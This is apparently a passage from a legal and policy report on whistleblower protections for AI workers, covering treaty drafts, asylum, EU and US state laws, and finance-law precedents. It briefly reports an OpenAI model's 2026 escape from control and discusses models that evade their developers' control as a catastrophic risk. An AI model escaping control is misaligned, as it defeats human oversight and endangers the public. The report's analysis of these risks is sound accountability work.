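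The same paragraph cancels secrecy agreements that would limit a protected disclosure, so an AI company could not sue an engineer for breaking such an agreement. Criminal law usually also requires officials to keep secrets, and cancelling their agreements would not remove that duty. They would have to rely on the ban on "civil or criminal actions".

Article X(2)(c) prohibits revealing a whistleblower's identity without authorization, so a government that leaked a name to a newspaper would breach the agreement even if nobody then harmed the person. Article X(2)(d) requires Parties to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, provide safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate secure transit.

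### Who would enforce the promises?

Suppose a Party arrests an engineer for telling the CTB about a secret training run. Another Party could raise the arrest under Article XI, and the accused government would have five days to explain it. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the Executive Council could find a violation. It could then demand extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include military strikes.

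None of these measures would necessarily free the engineer or get them compensation. Article XII allows Protective Actions only to prevent the development or deployment of superintelligence, so the secret run might justify them but the arrest would not. Sanctions could pressure the government, though few countries would accept the cost for one prisoner.

Because the Council acts by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding about an arrest it had made. If a third country had made the arrest, both would have to agree to act, and either might prefer to shield an ally. The version of the treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website would give other governments a larger role. Its Article III provides for a conference of all Parties that elects the council and considers the compliance matters the council reports. A retaliation case could therefore reach every member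 government, but only if the council reported it.

The engineer could not start any of these procedures. Both main drafts leave disputes to governments, so a government would have to decide that the case justified a dispute with the accused country. The government that received the report would have the best reason to act, because other insiders would hesitate to come forward if it abandoned the engineer. It might still not raise the dispute if it needed the accused country's help on something else.

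Experience with the UN Convention against Corruption suggests that states often neglect promises to protect whistleblowers. *Whistleblower Protections and International Law*, from the HKS Student Policy Review, reports that 70 percent of ratifying countries have national protections too weak to satisfy Article 33. That article only requires states to consider protection, so the figure presumably compares their laws with the protection it describes. The *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) from AIWI, a group that supports AI insiders, treats an agency with the power to act as at least as important as the protections themselves.

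The strongest remedy would be a right of appeal to an international body, as in the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention. Council of Europe members already accept something similar, since people can take them to the European Court of Human Rights, but the United States and China have never let their citizens take complaints to such a court. A more realistic first step would be an officer modelled on the Aarhus Convention's Special Rapporteur, who could contact a government within days of an arrest. The drafters would have to exempt this officer from Article III, which lets each Council member veto the CTB's decisions.

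### State secrets and espionage

Governments would resist these protections most where they run or classify the AI work themselves. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area). She finds it unclear how far existing law would protect the project's staff.

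Several American agencies have "dissent channels", through which employees can object to a policy or a safety decision. According to the US Office of Special Counsel, nobody has yet tested whether the whistleblower statutes cover people who use these channels. Contractors have had separate protection since a pilot program in 2013, which Congress made permanent in 2016. It covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but it excludes work for the intelligence agencies, which leaves a gap for secret projects. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a danger may be hard to prove for AI, because experts disagree about how likely the dangers are and when they might appear. She suggests that Congress explicitly protect the use of dissent channels and consider protecting people who reasonably believe their disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

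Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately, though longer halts would need more senior approval. Dissenters could stay anonymous by having someone else present their case. These measures could help an engineer who thinks a model is escaping control, but they would do much less for one who thinks the whole project breaks a treaty, because the complaint would go to people working for the government that ordered the project.

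Whistleblowers who send evidence abroad could face very severe sentences. American officials can often take classified evidence of wrongdoing to a domestic watchdog such as an inspector general, but anyone who gives defense information to another government, with reason to believe it will harm the United States or benefit that government, can face life in prison and in some cases death. In China, the ordinary sentence for illegally supplying state secrets to foreign organizations is five to ten years, and the gravest cases can bring life imprisonment or death.

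A treaty would therefore have to require each Party to change its secrecy and espionage laws so that an engineer could lawfully report classified evidence to the CTB. The MIRI draft implies this by banning criminal actions against whistleblowers, but unlike the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, it has no express exception to secrecy laws.

If an exception covered only the report itself, prosecutors could still get around it by charging the engineer with taking documents home, copying unrelated files or lying to investigators. To prevent this, the exception would need to cover whatever was reasonably necessary to make the report, and someone independent would have to check whether other charges were a pretext.

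Governments also have secrets that are worth keeping. A report on a forbidden run at a military laboratory might reveal the site's location and what else happens there. Article X(1)(a) requires the CTB to protect state secrets, but the CTB must also pass everything it receives to both Washington and Beijing, so an American secret in a report would reach China. Both countries would more easily accept an exception limited to the existence, place, dates and size of a suspected run. But that exception would be less useful against forbidden research, where the evidence often consists of details it wouldn't cover.

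Leaders could encourage reporting before legislatures changed any laws. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that they publicly call taking part in a secret AI project a serious offense, even when a superior orders it. It cites a 1973 directive from CIA director James Schlesinger ordering all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. They responded with nearly 700 pages of material, later known as the "Family Jewels". But those reports stayed inside the agency, and Schlesinger was asking mainly about his predecessors' conduct. A leader who had personally approved a secret AI project could issue the same order without meaning it.

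### Can a whistleblower be a refugee?

A whistleblower whose own government ignores the treaty may have to seek safety abroad. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people who are outside their own country and cannot rely on its protection because of a "well-founded fear of being persecuted". The persecution must be because of the person's race, nationality, religion, political opinion or social group. The textbook chapter *Nexus to civil or political status* explains that a claim without a link to one of these grounds must fail, however wrongful the danger.

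Whistleblowing is not one of the grounds for asylum, so an engineer would normally have to argue that the report expressed a political opinion. American courts have accepted this argument in corruption cases. In *Grava v. INS* (2000), immigration authorities had refused asylum to a Filipino whistleblower because they did not consider his opinions political. The federal appeals court for the western states reversed that decision, according to a lawyer's blog post, *in case of filipino asylum seeker* (2018). The National Whistleblower Center quotes the court as saying that reporting one's supervisors is not always political, but that exposing corrupt government officials can be.

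Later decisions helped people who had complained only at work. An immigration judge rejected Perez-Ramirez's claim because he had reported corruption to his superiors but not to the public. The same appeals court overturned that decision and held that an internal report was enough, Courthouse News reported. In *Ruqiang Yu v. Holder* (2012), a New York appeals court considered the case of a man who had opposed corruption at a state-owned workplace. Isaacson (2012) explains that such opposition may count as political even if the applicant cannot prove similar corruption elsewhere in the country.

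British judges took a narrower view of what counts as a political opinion in the case of Yuriy Storozhenko, a Ukrainian engineer. After a police car hit a girl, an apparently drunk officer broke Storozhenko's jaw with a baton. Storozhenko filed a complaint, and over the next two years he received threatening calls, three men beat him, and someone set fire to his door. An asylum tribunal believed that he was in danger but called it "manifestly artificial" to describe his complaint as a political opinion, since he was a crime victim seeking redress. On appeal, the England and Wales Court of Appeal emphasized in *Storozhenko v Secretary Of State For Home Department* (2001) that he was a private citizen who had not campaigned or gone to the press.

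The British judges also discussed a broader test from Canada's Supreme Court, under which a political opinion can concern any matter in which "the machinery of state, government, and policy may be engaged". People need not have expressed the opinion, or even hold it, as long as their persecutors believe they hold it. European Union law is similar. In the European Court of Justice's *Migracijos departamentas* (2023), a businessman said that well-connected rivals had used fabricated criminal charges to take over his project. The court reasoned that "political opinion" must have a broad meaning and can include a view about a persecutor's "policies or methods".

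An engineer who exposed a secret government AI project would have a good argument under the Canadian and European approaches. Building superintelligence in breach of a treaty is a matter of state policy, and the government would probably see the report as opposition, whatever the engineer's politics. Someone who exposed a private company would have a harder time. The case would resemble Storozhenko's if the company hired thugs and the police were merely slow to respond, but it would be closer to Grava's if officials had taken bribes to ignore the training run.

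The engineer would also have to show that the expected harm amounts to persecution. Losing a job is rarely enough. Under EU law, persecution can include "prosecution or punishment which is disproportionate or discriminatory", so a long prison sentence might qualify. The home government would reply that every country punishes people for revealing secrets. The treaty would help the engineer even if the government ignored it, because an asylum judge could see that the government was punishing conduct it had promised to protect.

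The Refugee Convention may not protect foreign employees, because it applies to danger in a person's country of nationality. For example, an Indian citizen who works in California and reveals a secret American project may fear prison in the United States. If India is safe for them, they would not be a refugee, even though India might later agree to extradite them to the United States. Article X(2)(d) of the MIRI draft would cover this person, because it requires neither persecution nor a particular nationality.

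Another suggestion by Scher and colleagues could undermine that protection. In a footnote, they propose that states explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence, at the expense of everyone on Earth, as a crime against humanity. The Refugee Convention excludes people when there are serious reasons to believe they have committed such a crime. A researcher who reported a secret project after working on it for a year could lose refugee status because of that work. If states adopted the idea, they would need an exception for people who come forward.

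Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the Refugee Convention may need an amendment or a supplementary agreement to cover AI whistleblowers. Their asylum clause could partly serve that purpose, but it has no rule on who decides whether someone qualifies or which Party must take them in, so each government could wait for another to volunteer. Article X also does not mention extradition, so a host country might have to choose between protecting the whistleblower and honoring an older extradition treaty.

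### Why Cold War defectors are a weak precedent

Scher and colleagues cite two American laws as evidence that asylum is practical. The CIA Act of 1949 allowed the government to admit up to a hundred defectors a year, with their immediate families, if this served national security or the intelligence mission. The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 provided up to 750 visas for experts from the former Soviet Union in nuclear, chemical, biological and other advanced technology.

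These laws show that a government can move people with sensitive knowledge quickly when it wants to. A hundred places a year would probably be enough. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, so a hundred places would cover one in fifty of them each year.

But under both laws, officials chose people who were useful to the United States. A defector with little to offer had no right to be admitted, and the scientists received visas for their expertise, whether or not they had reported anything. Under a general right, a country would also have to admit people whose information was unwelcome, such as an engineer who had exposed a close ally. It would have to admit an electrician who had seen one hidden rack of chips on the same terms as a famous researcher.

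Asylum for AI researchers could look like recruitment. If a leading Chinese engineer reported a violation and moved to California, the United States would gain an expert as well as the evidence. China might suspect that American officials had encouraged the report to recruit the engineer. To reduce this suspicion, a treaty could resettle whistleblowers in countries without frontier AI laboratories or bar them from AI work for a few years, though a work ban would make reporting less attractive.

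Refugee status also cannot help someone who cannot leave, because the Refugee Convention applies only to people who are already outside their own country and does not oblige any government to let them out. The MIRI draft's safe-conduct documents are meant to fill this gap. But if the whistleblower had to request them from the home government, the request would reveal the report. Documents issued by another Party would work only if border guards at home accepted them.

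Taking refuge in a foreign embassy may not get a whistleblower out of the country. In 1949 the Peruvian politician Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre took refuge in Colombia's embassy in Lima. Colombia demanded safe passage for him, but in 1950 the International Court of Justice ruled that Peru was not obliged to grant it, and he remained in the embassy until 1954. The MIRI draft would improve on this by making it a violation to restrict a whistleblower's movement, but a government willing to break that rule could still stop the person at the airport.

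Relatives who stay behind may be in even more danger. Perez-Ramirez's parents continued to receive threats after he fled, and someone killed several of their animals. The MIRI draft is right to include families in its asylum clause, but secretly moving a whole family out is much harder than moving one person.

### Reporting without leaving

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that people in a country that watches its AI staff closely report face to face, by visiting a building that the verifying side secures, perhaps near the laboratory. Baker and colleagues note that encrypted email and anonymity software such as Tor do not protect people whose computers the state has compromised or whose screens a camera can see.

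The laboratory would have to send many employees there at regular intervals, so that a visit would not mark anyone as an informant. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that a long conversation would not give anyone away either.

During the visit, the employee could use a computer supplied by the laboratory to read its official declarations about their own work. Representatives of both sides would be in the room, positioned where neither could see the screen. The employee could then notice a false statement without giving the inspectors the company's code. The inspectors could copy only a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the files. They could compare it with the hash of the declarations they had received elsewhere to check whether the laboratory had given its own staff a different version.

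The two sides would agree beforehand on what inspectors could ask, and the ban on handing over models, data or code would also apply. The laboratory could ask its employees afterwards whether the inspectors had kept to the agreed questions. This questioning protects trade secrets, but it also gives managers an excuse to interrogate employees about what they told the inspectors.

The visits would not require many staff. Meta lists 529 contributors to its Llama 3 model. If each went for half an hour every three months, the building would receive eight or nine visitors per working day, which a single room could handle. It would be impractical to include every employee of a large supplier such as the chipmaker TSMC, which has around 100,000, so Baker and colleagues would limit visits mainly to the most relevant staff.

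A three-month schedule would be too slow for some violations. In the earlier example, an engineer learned of a run on day 7, and the run would pass the MIRI draft's limit on day 14.6. If visits were spread evenly, the engineer would have about an 8 percent chance of a visit in time. If six people knew and their visits were scheduled independently, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them had a visit in time, and that person would still have to speak. The design suits the projects Baker and colleagues have in mind, which use thousands of chips for several months. For shorter runs, employees would also need a way to request an urgent visit without their managers knowing, which is difficult under close surveillance.

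The laboratory could also omit from the list people who know about a violation. Inspectors could look for missing names in published research and social media, and test whether visitors have the knowledge their jobs require. Those checks would work fairly well at a known company but not for a secret military project that had never declared any staff. Baker and colleagues also concede that a determined government might divide the work so that few people understood it, and choose those few for their loyalty.

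The MIRI draft promises confidential channels, but its plan for interviews is weaker on confidentiality. Article IX lets American and Chinese officials question researchers, and it allows the researcher's home state to oversee the interview, supposedly to prevent misconduct. Few people would accuse their government while one of its officials is listening. Scher and Thiergart earlier recommended neutral settings and safety guarantees, which would fit the draft's promise better.

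A government might object that this is espionage, since employees would be meeting foreign inspectors in private and telling them things it wanted to hide. Baker and colleagues reply that governments may see a formal whistleblower program as legitimate because they have agreed to it and to its limits, whereas spies work without consent and take whatever they can. This is a good answer for the inspectors' visits, provided the government has also changed its secrecy laws. It is less convincing for the MIRI draft as a whole, which also protects an engineer who bypasses the inspectors and takes the evidence straight to a rival government's intelligence service.

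## What do AI laws in the European Union and the United States protect?

Current laws mainly protect people who report that an AI company has broken the law. Since August 2026, people in the European Union who learn through their work of a breach of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, have had strong protection for reporting it. California also protects employees who report a danger that breaks no law, but only if their job involves managing such risks and the danger could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In August 2026, the US Congress was still considering its first protections for AI whistleblowers.

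Both treaty drafts would depend on national laws like these to give a dismissed engineer a remedy.

### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that member states had to write into their own laws by December 2021. It covers people who learned of a breach through work, including civil servants, self-employed contractors, shareholders, trainees and the staff of suppliers. It also covers former employees, and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. Colleagues and relatives who could suffer at work because of the report are protected too, whereas the MIRI draft does not make clear whether colleagues are.

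The report must concern a breach of EU rules in certain fields, such as product safety or public health. Breaches include conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of the rules, and a report may concern a breach that is "very likely to occur". Whistleblowers need only reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true and that the Directive covered it, so they keep their protection if they make an honest mistake about the facts or the law.

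They may report to their employer or directly to a public authority. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel. The recipient normally has seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to explain how it is responding, though authorities can take six months in justified cases. These deadlines improve on the MIRI draft, which sets none, but they are too slow for a short training run. In the earlier example, an engineer reported a 2,000-chip run on day 7. An authority that used its full seven days would acknowledge the report on day 14, little more than half a day before the run reached the MIRI draft's limit.

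The Directive also protects people who go public, on any of these conditions:

- They reported to an authority, and it took no appropriate action in time.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or achieve little, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

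The third condition would be especially useful in the treaty drafts, where the official recipient may be involved in the violation.

The rule on proof is probably the most valuable protection for a dismissed employee. Once employees show that they made a report and suffered harm, the court must presume retaliation unless the employer proves that it had good reasons. This would matter in a dispute like the one over Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal from OpenAI, if the employee's concerns counted as a report of a breach. Member states must also provide full compensation and make temporary court orders available while a case continues. Employees cannot sign these rights away, so a non-disparagement agreement like Daniel Kokotajlo's could not block a report that met the Directive's conditions.

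### How the AI Act extended this protection to AI

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. Article 87 took effect on August 2, 2026. The EU had amended the Act a few days earlier and moved several other dates, but it kept this one, as the timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. Before August, people who reported breaches of the Act were automatically protected only if the matter also fell under other EU rules, such as those on product safety or privacy, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

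The extension can protect employees who report a dangerous model without showing that the model itself is illegal. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that companies providing the most advanced general-purpose models must address risks of large-scale harm, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. An employee therefore needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the company has failed to deal with the danger as the Act requires. This partly closes the gap that the "Right to Warn" signatories complained about in 2024.

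Whistleblowers can report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. People with a professional connection to a provider can send the office documents anonymously in any EU language, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. A secure inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who the whistleblower is, which makes an anonymous report much easier to assess. If the company later identifies the whistleblower and retaliates, the Directive still applies.

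The AI Office can also act on what it learns. The European Union's July 2026 amendments let it inspect companies whose AI systems run on their own general-purpose models. Its officials may enter business premises, copy records and question staff. A company that refuses an inspection can face penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. But the premises must be in the EU, and most frontier AI companies are based elsewhere. An engineer in San Francisco could use the reporting tool, but a California court would be unlikely to apply the Directive if the company then fired them.

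The AI Act also does not apply to models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes as well. The Directive leaves national security to the member states and does not override their rules on classified information. An engineer who revealed a secret government project would therefore get little protection from either law.

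National laws may also be out of date. The Directive binds governments rather than employers, so a dismissed engineer would usually sue under the national law that implements it. If that law lists the EU rules it covers and the legislature has not added the AI Act, the company could argue that the law does not protect the engineer's report.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. That is a hundred times the limit in the treaty drafts, so a company could greatly exceed that limit without coming under SB 53. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have crossed California's threshold, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

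All employees of these companies can safely report a breach of SB 53, such as a misleading public statement about catastrophic risks, to the government. Only a "covered employee" can safely report a danger that breaks no law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harmful theft of a model's weights and deaths caused by a model that escapes control.

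It is unclear how many people that definition covers. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, because their work helps prevent theft of the weights, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. The definition probably excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior. Early drafts of the bill included contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggests that a good lawyer could still argue that some of them are covered.

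Covered employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk by its scale (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage) and by how the harm comes about. All the harm must arise from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

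1. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out some serious dangers. If criminals directed a model to attack a hospital network, the second condition would not apply, however many patients died. A model that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents could also fall outside the definition. An employee who foresaw the OpenAI model's 2026 escape could have pointed to the third condition, but would also have needed reason to think that a single escape could cause harm on the scale the definition requires. The law also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so it would be hard to use against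 a secret federal project.

The Institute for Law & AI worries that such a high threshold will discourage employees from speaking up, because nobody can calculate how many people a new kind of risk might harm. The "reasonable cause to believe" test is fairly forgiving and doesn't require a precise forecast. But someone who depends on their salary may not want to risk it on whether a judge agrees that 50 victims were foreseeable.

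Covered employees may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The law does not protect disclosures to the press, even in an emergency. Employees could also mistakenly send warnings to the state's Office of Emergency Services, because companies must report critical safety incidents there. That office is not on the list of recipients for catastrophic risks, so an employee who writes to it is protected only if the report concerns a breach of law.

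Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must update the whistleblower monthly and share the reports quarterly with all directors except those the whistleblower has accused. But if only a small safety team can use the channel, managers may easily guess who wrote a report, and the law does not expressly forbid them from trying to identify the whistleblower.

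The law's remedies are stronger than its definitions. Under the text that FindLaw reproduces, employees must show that their report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can temporarily stop the retaliation, and must consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from reporting. The court's order stays in force during an appeal. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that employees can also recover damages and legal fees.

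Fines matter much less because California can impose only up to $10,000 for retaliation, according to the Institute for Law & AI, while the maximum for other violations of SB 53 is $1 million. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the company or the state attorney general. In March 2026, New York removed the entire whistleblower section while bringing the rest of the law closer to California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

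New York's general employment law is unusually broad, which partly offsets the loss. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects people in any industry who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and since 2022 it has covered former employees and individual contractors. It sets no minimum number of victims. Employees must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, but exceptions include cases of imminent and serious danger.

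Illinois followed California more closely. The governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it also takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The enacted law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, repeats California's narrow definition of a covered employee. An earlier version of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, added the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients, which would avoid the problem in California's law.

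People cannot sue under Illinois's SB 315, but the law amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to ban retaliation for good-faith reports that a company has violated SB 315, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Since 2025, the general act has also covered reports of substantial and specific dangers. An employee outside the safety team may therefore be better protected under the general act than under the AI law.

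| | California: SB 53 | New York: Section 740 | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report a lawful danger | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Same as California |
| How great a danger | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | "Substantial and specific" | Same as California |
| Recipients | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Supervisors and public bodies | Same as California, plus the emergency agency in the earlier bill |
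| Main remedies | Damages, court orders, legal fees | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages | Lawsuits under the general Whistleblower Act |
| Status | In force | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

The AI-specific state laws may not last. Cooley reports that in March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override them. General employment laws like New York's would be more likely to survive, depending on the wording Congress chose.

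### "Substantial and specific danger" in the federal proposals

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI employees who report a breach of law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that the breach or danger exists, and could report it inside or outside the company. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, expressly including contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill. The amendment had the best chance of a vote because Congress treats that bill as one it must pass. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has a whistleblower clause. All three were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed them in August 2026.

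Federal law has used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades to protect government employees. The case of Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, made its meaning clearer. She lost her job after telling the *Washington Post* that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court said that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may occur and how serious it would be. In 2011, Chambers won her job back. Her warnings concerned ordinary dangers such as traffic accidents, which supports the view of Sayidali and colleagues that courts do not require a catastrophe.

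AI warnings will often be strong on seriousness but weak on the other two factors. If tests show that a particular model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen, the danger is fairly specific. A researcher who thinks that some future model may escape human control within ten years has a much weaker case, because the court said that harm in speculative or improbable conditions should not count. The phrase would therefore protect many more warnings than California's threshold, but perhaps not the warnings about superintelligence that most concern the treaty drafters.

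### A lawful danger under each law

In the earlier example, a company fires an engineer for warning managers, and then a regulator, that a model in training could help an amateur make a biological weapon. This time the engineer maintains the computing cluster and has no safety duties, and the company is large enough to come under all these laws.

In the EU, if the company planned to release the model without adequate safeguards, the engineer could report a likely breach of the company's duty under the AI Act to address large-scale risks. The engineer would not lose protection for misreading the Act, as long as the misreading was reasonable. If the model was only for internal research, the Directive would probably not apply, and the engineer would have to rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, whose protection is less predictable.

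In California, the engineer would probably not be protected, even though the law probably covers this kind of danger. A colleague on the biological risk team who sent the attorney general the same warning would have a good claim. The engineer's best chance of protection would be to find a breach of law, such as a public statement in which the company had understated the risk.

The engineer would be better protected in New York, because they have already raised the matter with managers and have test results for a particular model. Illinois's general law should also help. No federal law clearly covers the engineer, though Grassley's bill probably would.

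Chinese law offers even less protection. China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI let users complain to the authorities about services that break the law, but the rules do not apply to models that a company has not offered to the public. The Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report conduct that endangers network security and requires the authorities to keep the informant's details confidential. Neither would clearly stop a company from dismissing an engineer for warning about a lawful, unreleased model.

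A treaty's whistleblower clause would add little protection for this warning. The MIRI draft would probably not cover it, because the danger is less severe than human extinction. The Miotti draft probably would cover it, but a government might claim that a law like SB 53 already provides "appropriate protections". The engineer could reply that the draft's definition includes "any individual", not just safety staff.

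The limit on computation would help the engineer more, because if the run exceeded 10^24 FLOP without permission, the engineer could report that without having to prove anything about biological weapons. The MIRI draft would protect a contractor in California or a civil servant working on a secret project who made the same report, and the report could go to the CTB or another government. None of the laws above makes a foreign government or an international body like the CTB an official recipient of reports.

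The MIRI draft treaty bans retaliation but does not specify who has to prove it, so in many countries the engineer would have to prove the managers' motive. The drafters could borrow the Directive's presumption in the whistleblower's favor, which 27 countries have already agreed to and which would take one sentence to add.

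## How does whistleblower law in finance compare?

American finance law lets whistleblowers bring their own legal claims and pays them a share of the money the government collects, neither of which the AI drafts offer. It is narrower in other respects. The report must concern fraud or a breach of financial rules, and employees who work abroad usually have no American protection from retaliation. Under one of the two main statutes, someone who warns only a manager has no protection, which should worry anyone drafting a treaty that limits who may receive a report.

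Sayidali and colleagues point out that both statutes followed a crisis. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after an accounting fraud destroyed the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis. In August 2001 an Enron vice president, Sherron Watkins, had warned the chairman about the company's accounts. Within days an outside lawyer advised Enron that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers.

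### Sarbanes-Oxley: a claim for employees who report fraud

Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, prohibits publicly traded companies from punishing "an employee" who reports fraud. The ban also covers subsidiaries included in a company's consolidated accounts, credit rating agencies, and the contractors and agents of all these firms.

Until the Supreme Court decided *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), it was unclear whether a contractor's employees could sue. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private firms that ran the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds were public companies but had no employees, so a law that protected only public companies' employees would have covered nobody who worked on the funds. The Court ruled six to three for Lawson and Zang. The dissenters warned that even an executive's household staff might now be able to sue.

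The ruling might give staff at a privately held AI laboratory a claim if the laboratory was a contractor for a public company, even though the laboratory itself is outside section 806. The Court did not decide how close the link between the contract and the fraud must be.

The law covers reports of mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, breaches of any rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and breaches of federal law on fraud against shareholders. The whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that the conduct is a violation. Building a dangerous AI model is not on this list, so an engineer would normally have to connect the danger to a false statement. For example, a company that told investors it had tested a model for biological risks, when it had not, might be committing securities fraud.

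Employees can report to a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to investigate misconduct, but not to the press. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled against two auditors whom Boeing had fired for telling a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in its financial controls.

An employee who suffers retaliation has to follow a set procedure:

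1. The employee files a complaint with the Labor Department within 180 days of the retaliation, or of learning about it.
2. The department investigates and can order the employer to take the employee back.
3. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, and the employee did not cause the delay in bad faith, the employee can start again in a federal court and ask for a jury.
4. An employee who wins gets the job back with the same seniority, lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees.

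Employers cannot make staff sign these rights away or agree in advance to take such disputes to private arbitration.

The rules on proof come from an aviation safety law. Employees must show that their report was a "contributing factor" in the employer's decision. The employer must then prove that it would have made the same decision without the report. California's SB 53 copied these rules.

In *Murray v. UBS* (2024) the Supreme Court considered whether employees must also prove that the employer meant to retaliate. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant it. UBS dismissed him in 2012 and said it was cutting jobs. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because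 the judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent.

The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Murray, reasoning that an employer's motive doesn't matter if the report contributed to the decision. Even a manager who moved a whistleblower elsewhere, sincerely believing they would be happier there, could break the law. This helps employees greatly, because managers rarely write down their hostility. But in 2025, 13 years after Murray lost his job, the appeals court threw out the verdict again because of how the judge had explained "contributing" to the jury.

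### Dodd-Frank: awards paid from fines

Section 922 of Dodd-Frank was meant to bring information to the SEC by paying whistleblowers for it. To qualify under the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–6*, a person must volunteer original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. Information is original if the SEC did not already know it and it comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis. The SEC must pay qualifying whistleblowers a combined 10 to 30 percent of what it collects.

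The percentage applies only to money collected. If a court orders a company to pay $50 million and the SEC recovers $20 million, the whistleblowers share between $2 million and $6 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions to investigators and identified key witnesses, but received no payment because the SEC had not collected anything when it decided the claim.

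To set an award within the range, the SEC considers how significant the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. It can reduce an award if the whistleblower unreasonably delayed reporting, or took part in or profited from the misconduct. In fiscal year 2025, it made eight reductions for delay and four for participation or profit. Since 2020, it has presumed the full 30 percent in straightforward cases where that would be $5 million or less, which covers collections of up to about $16.7 million.

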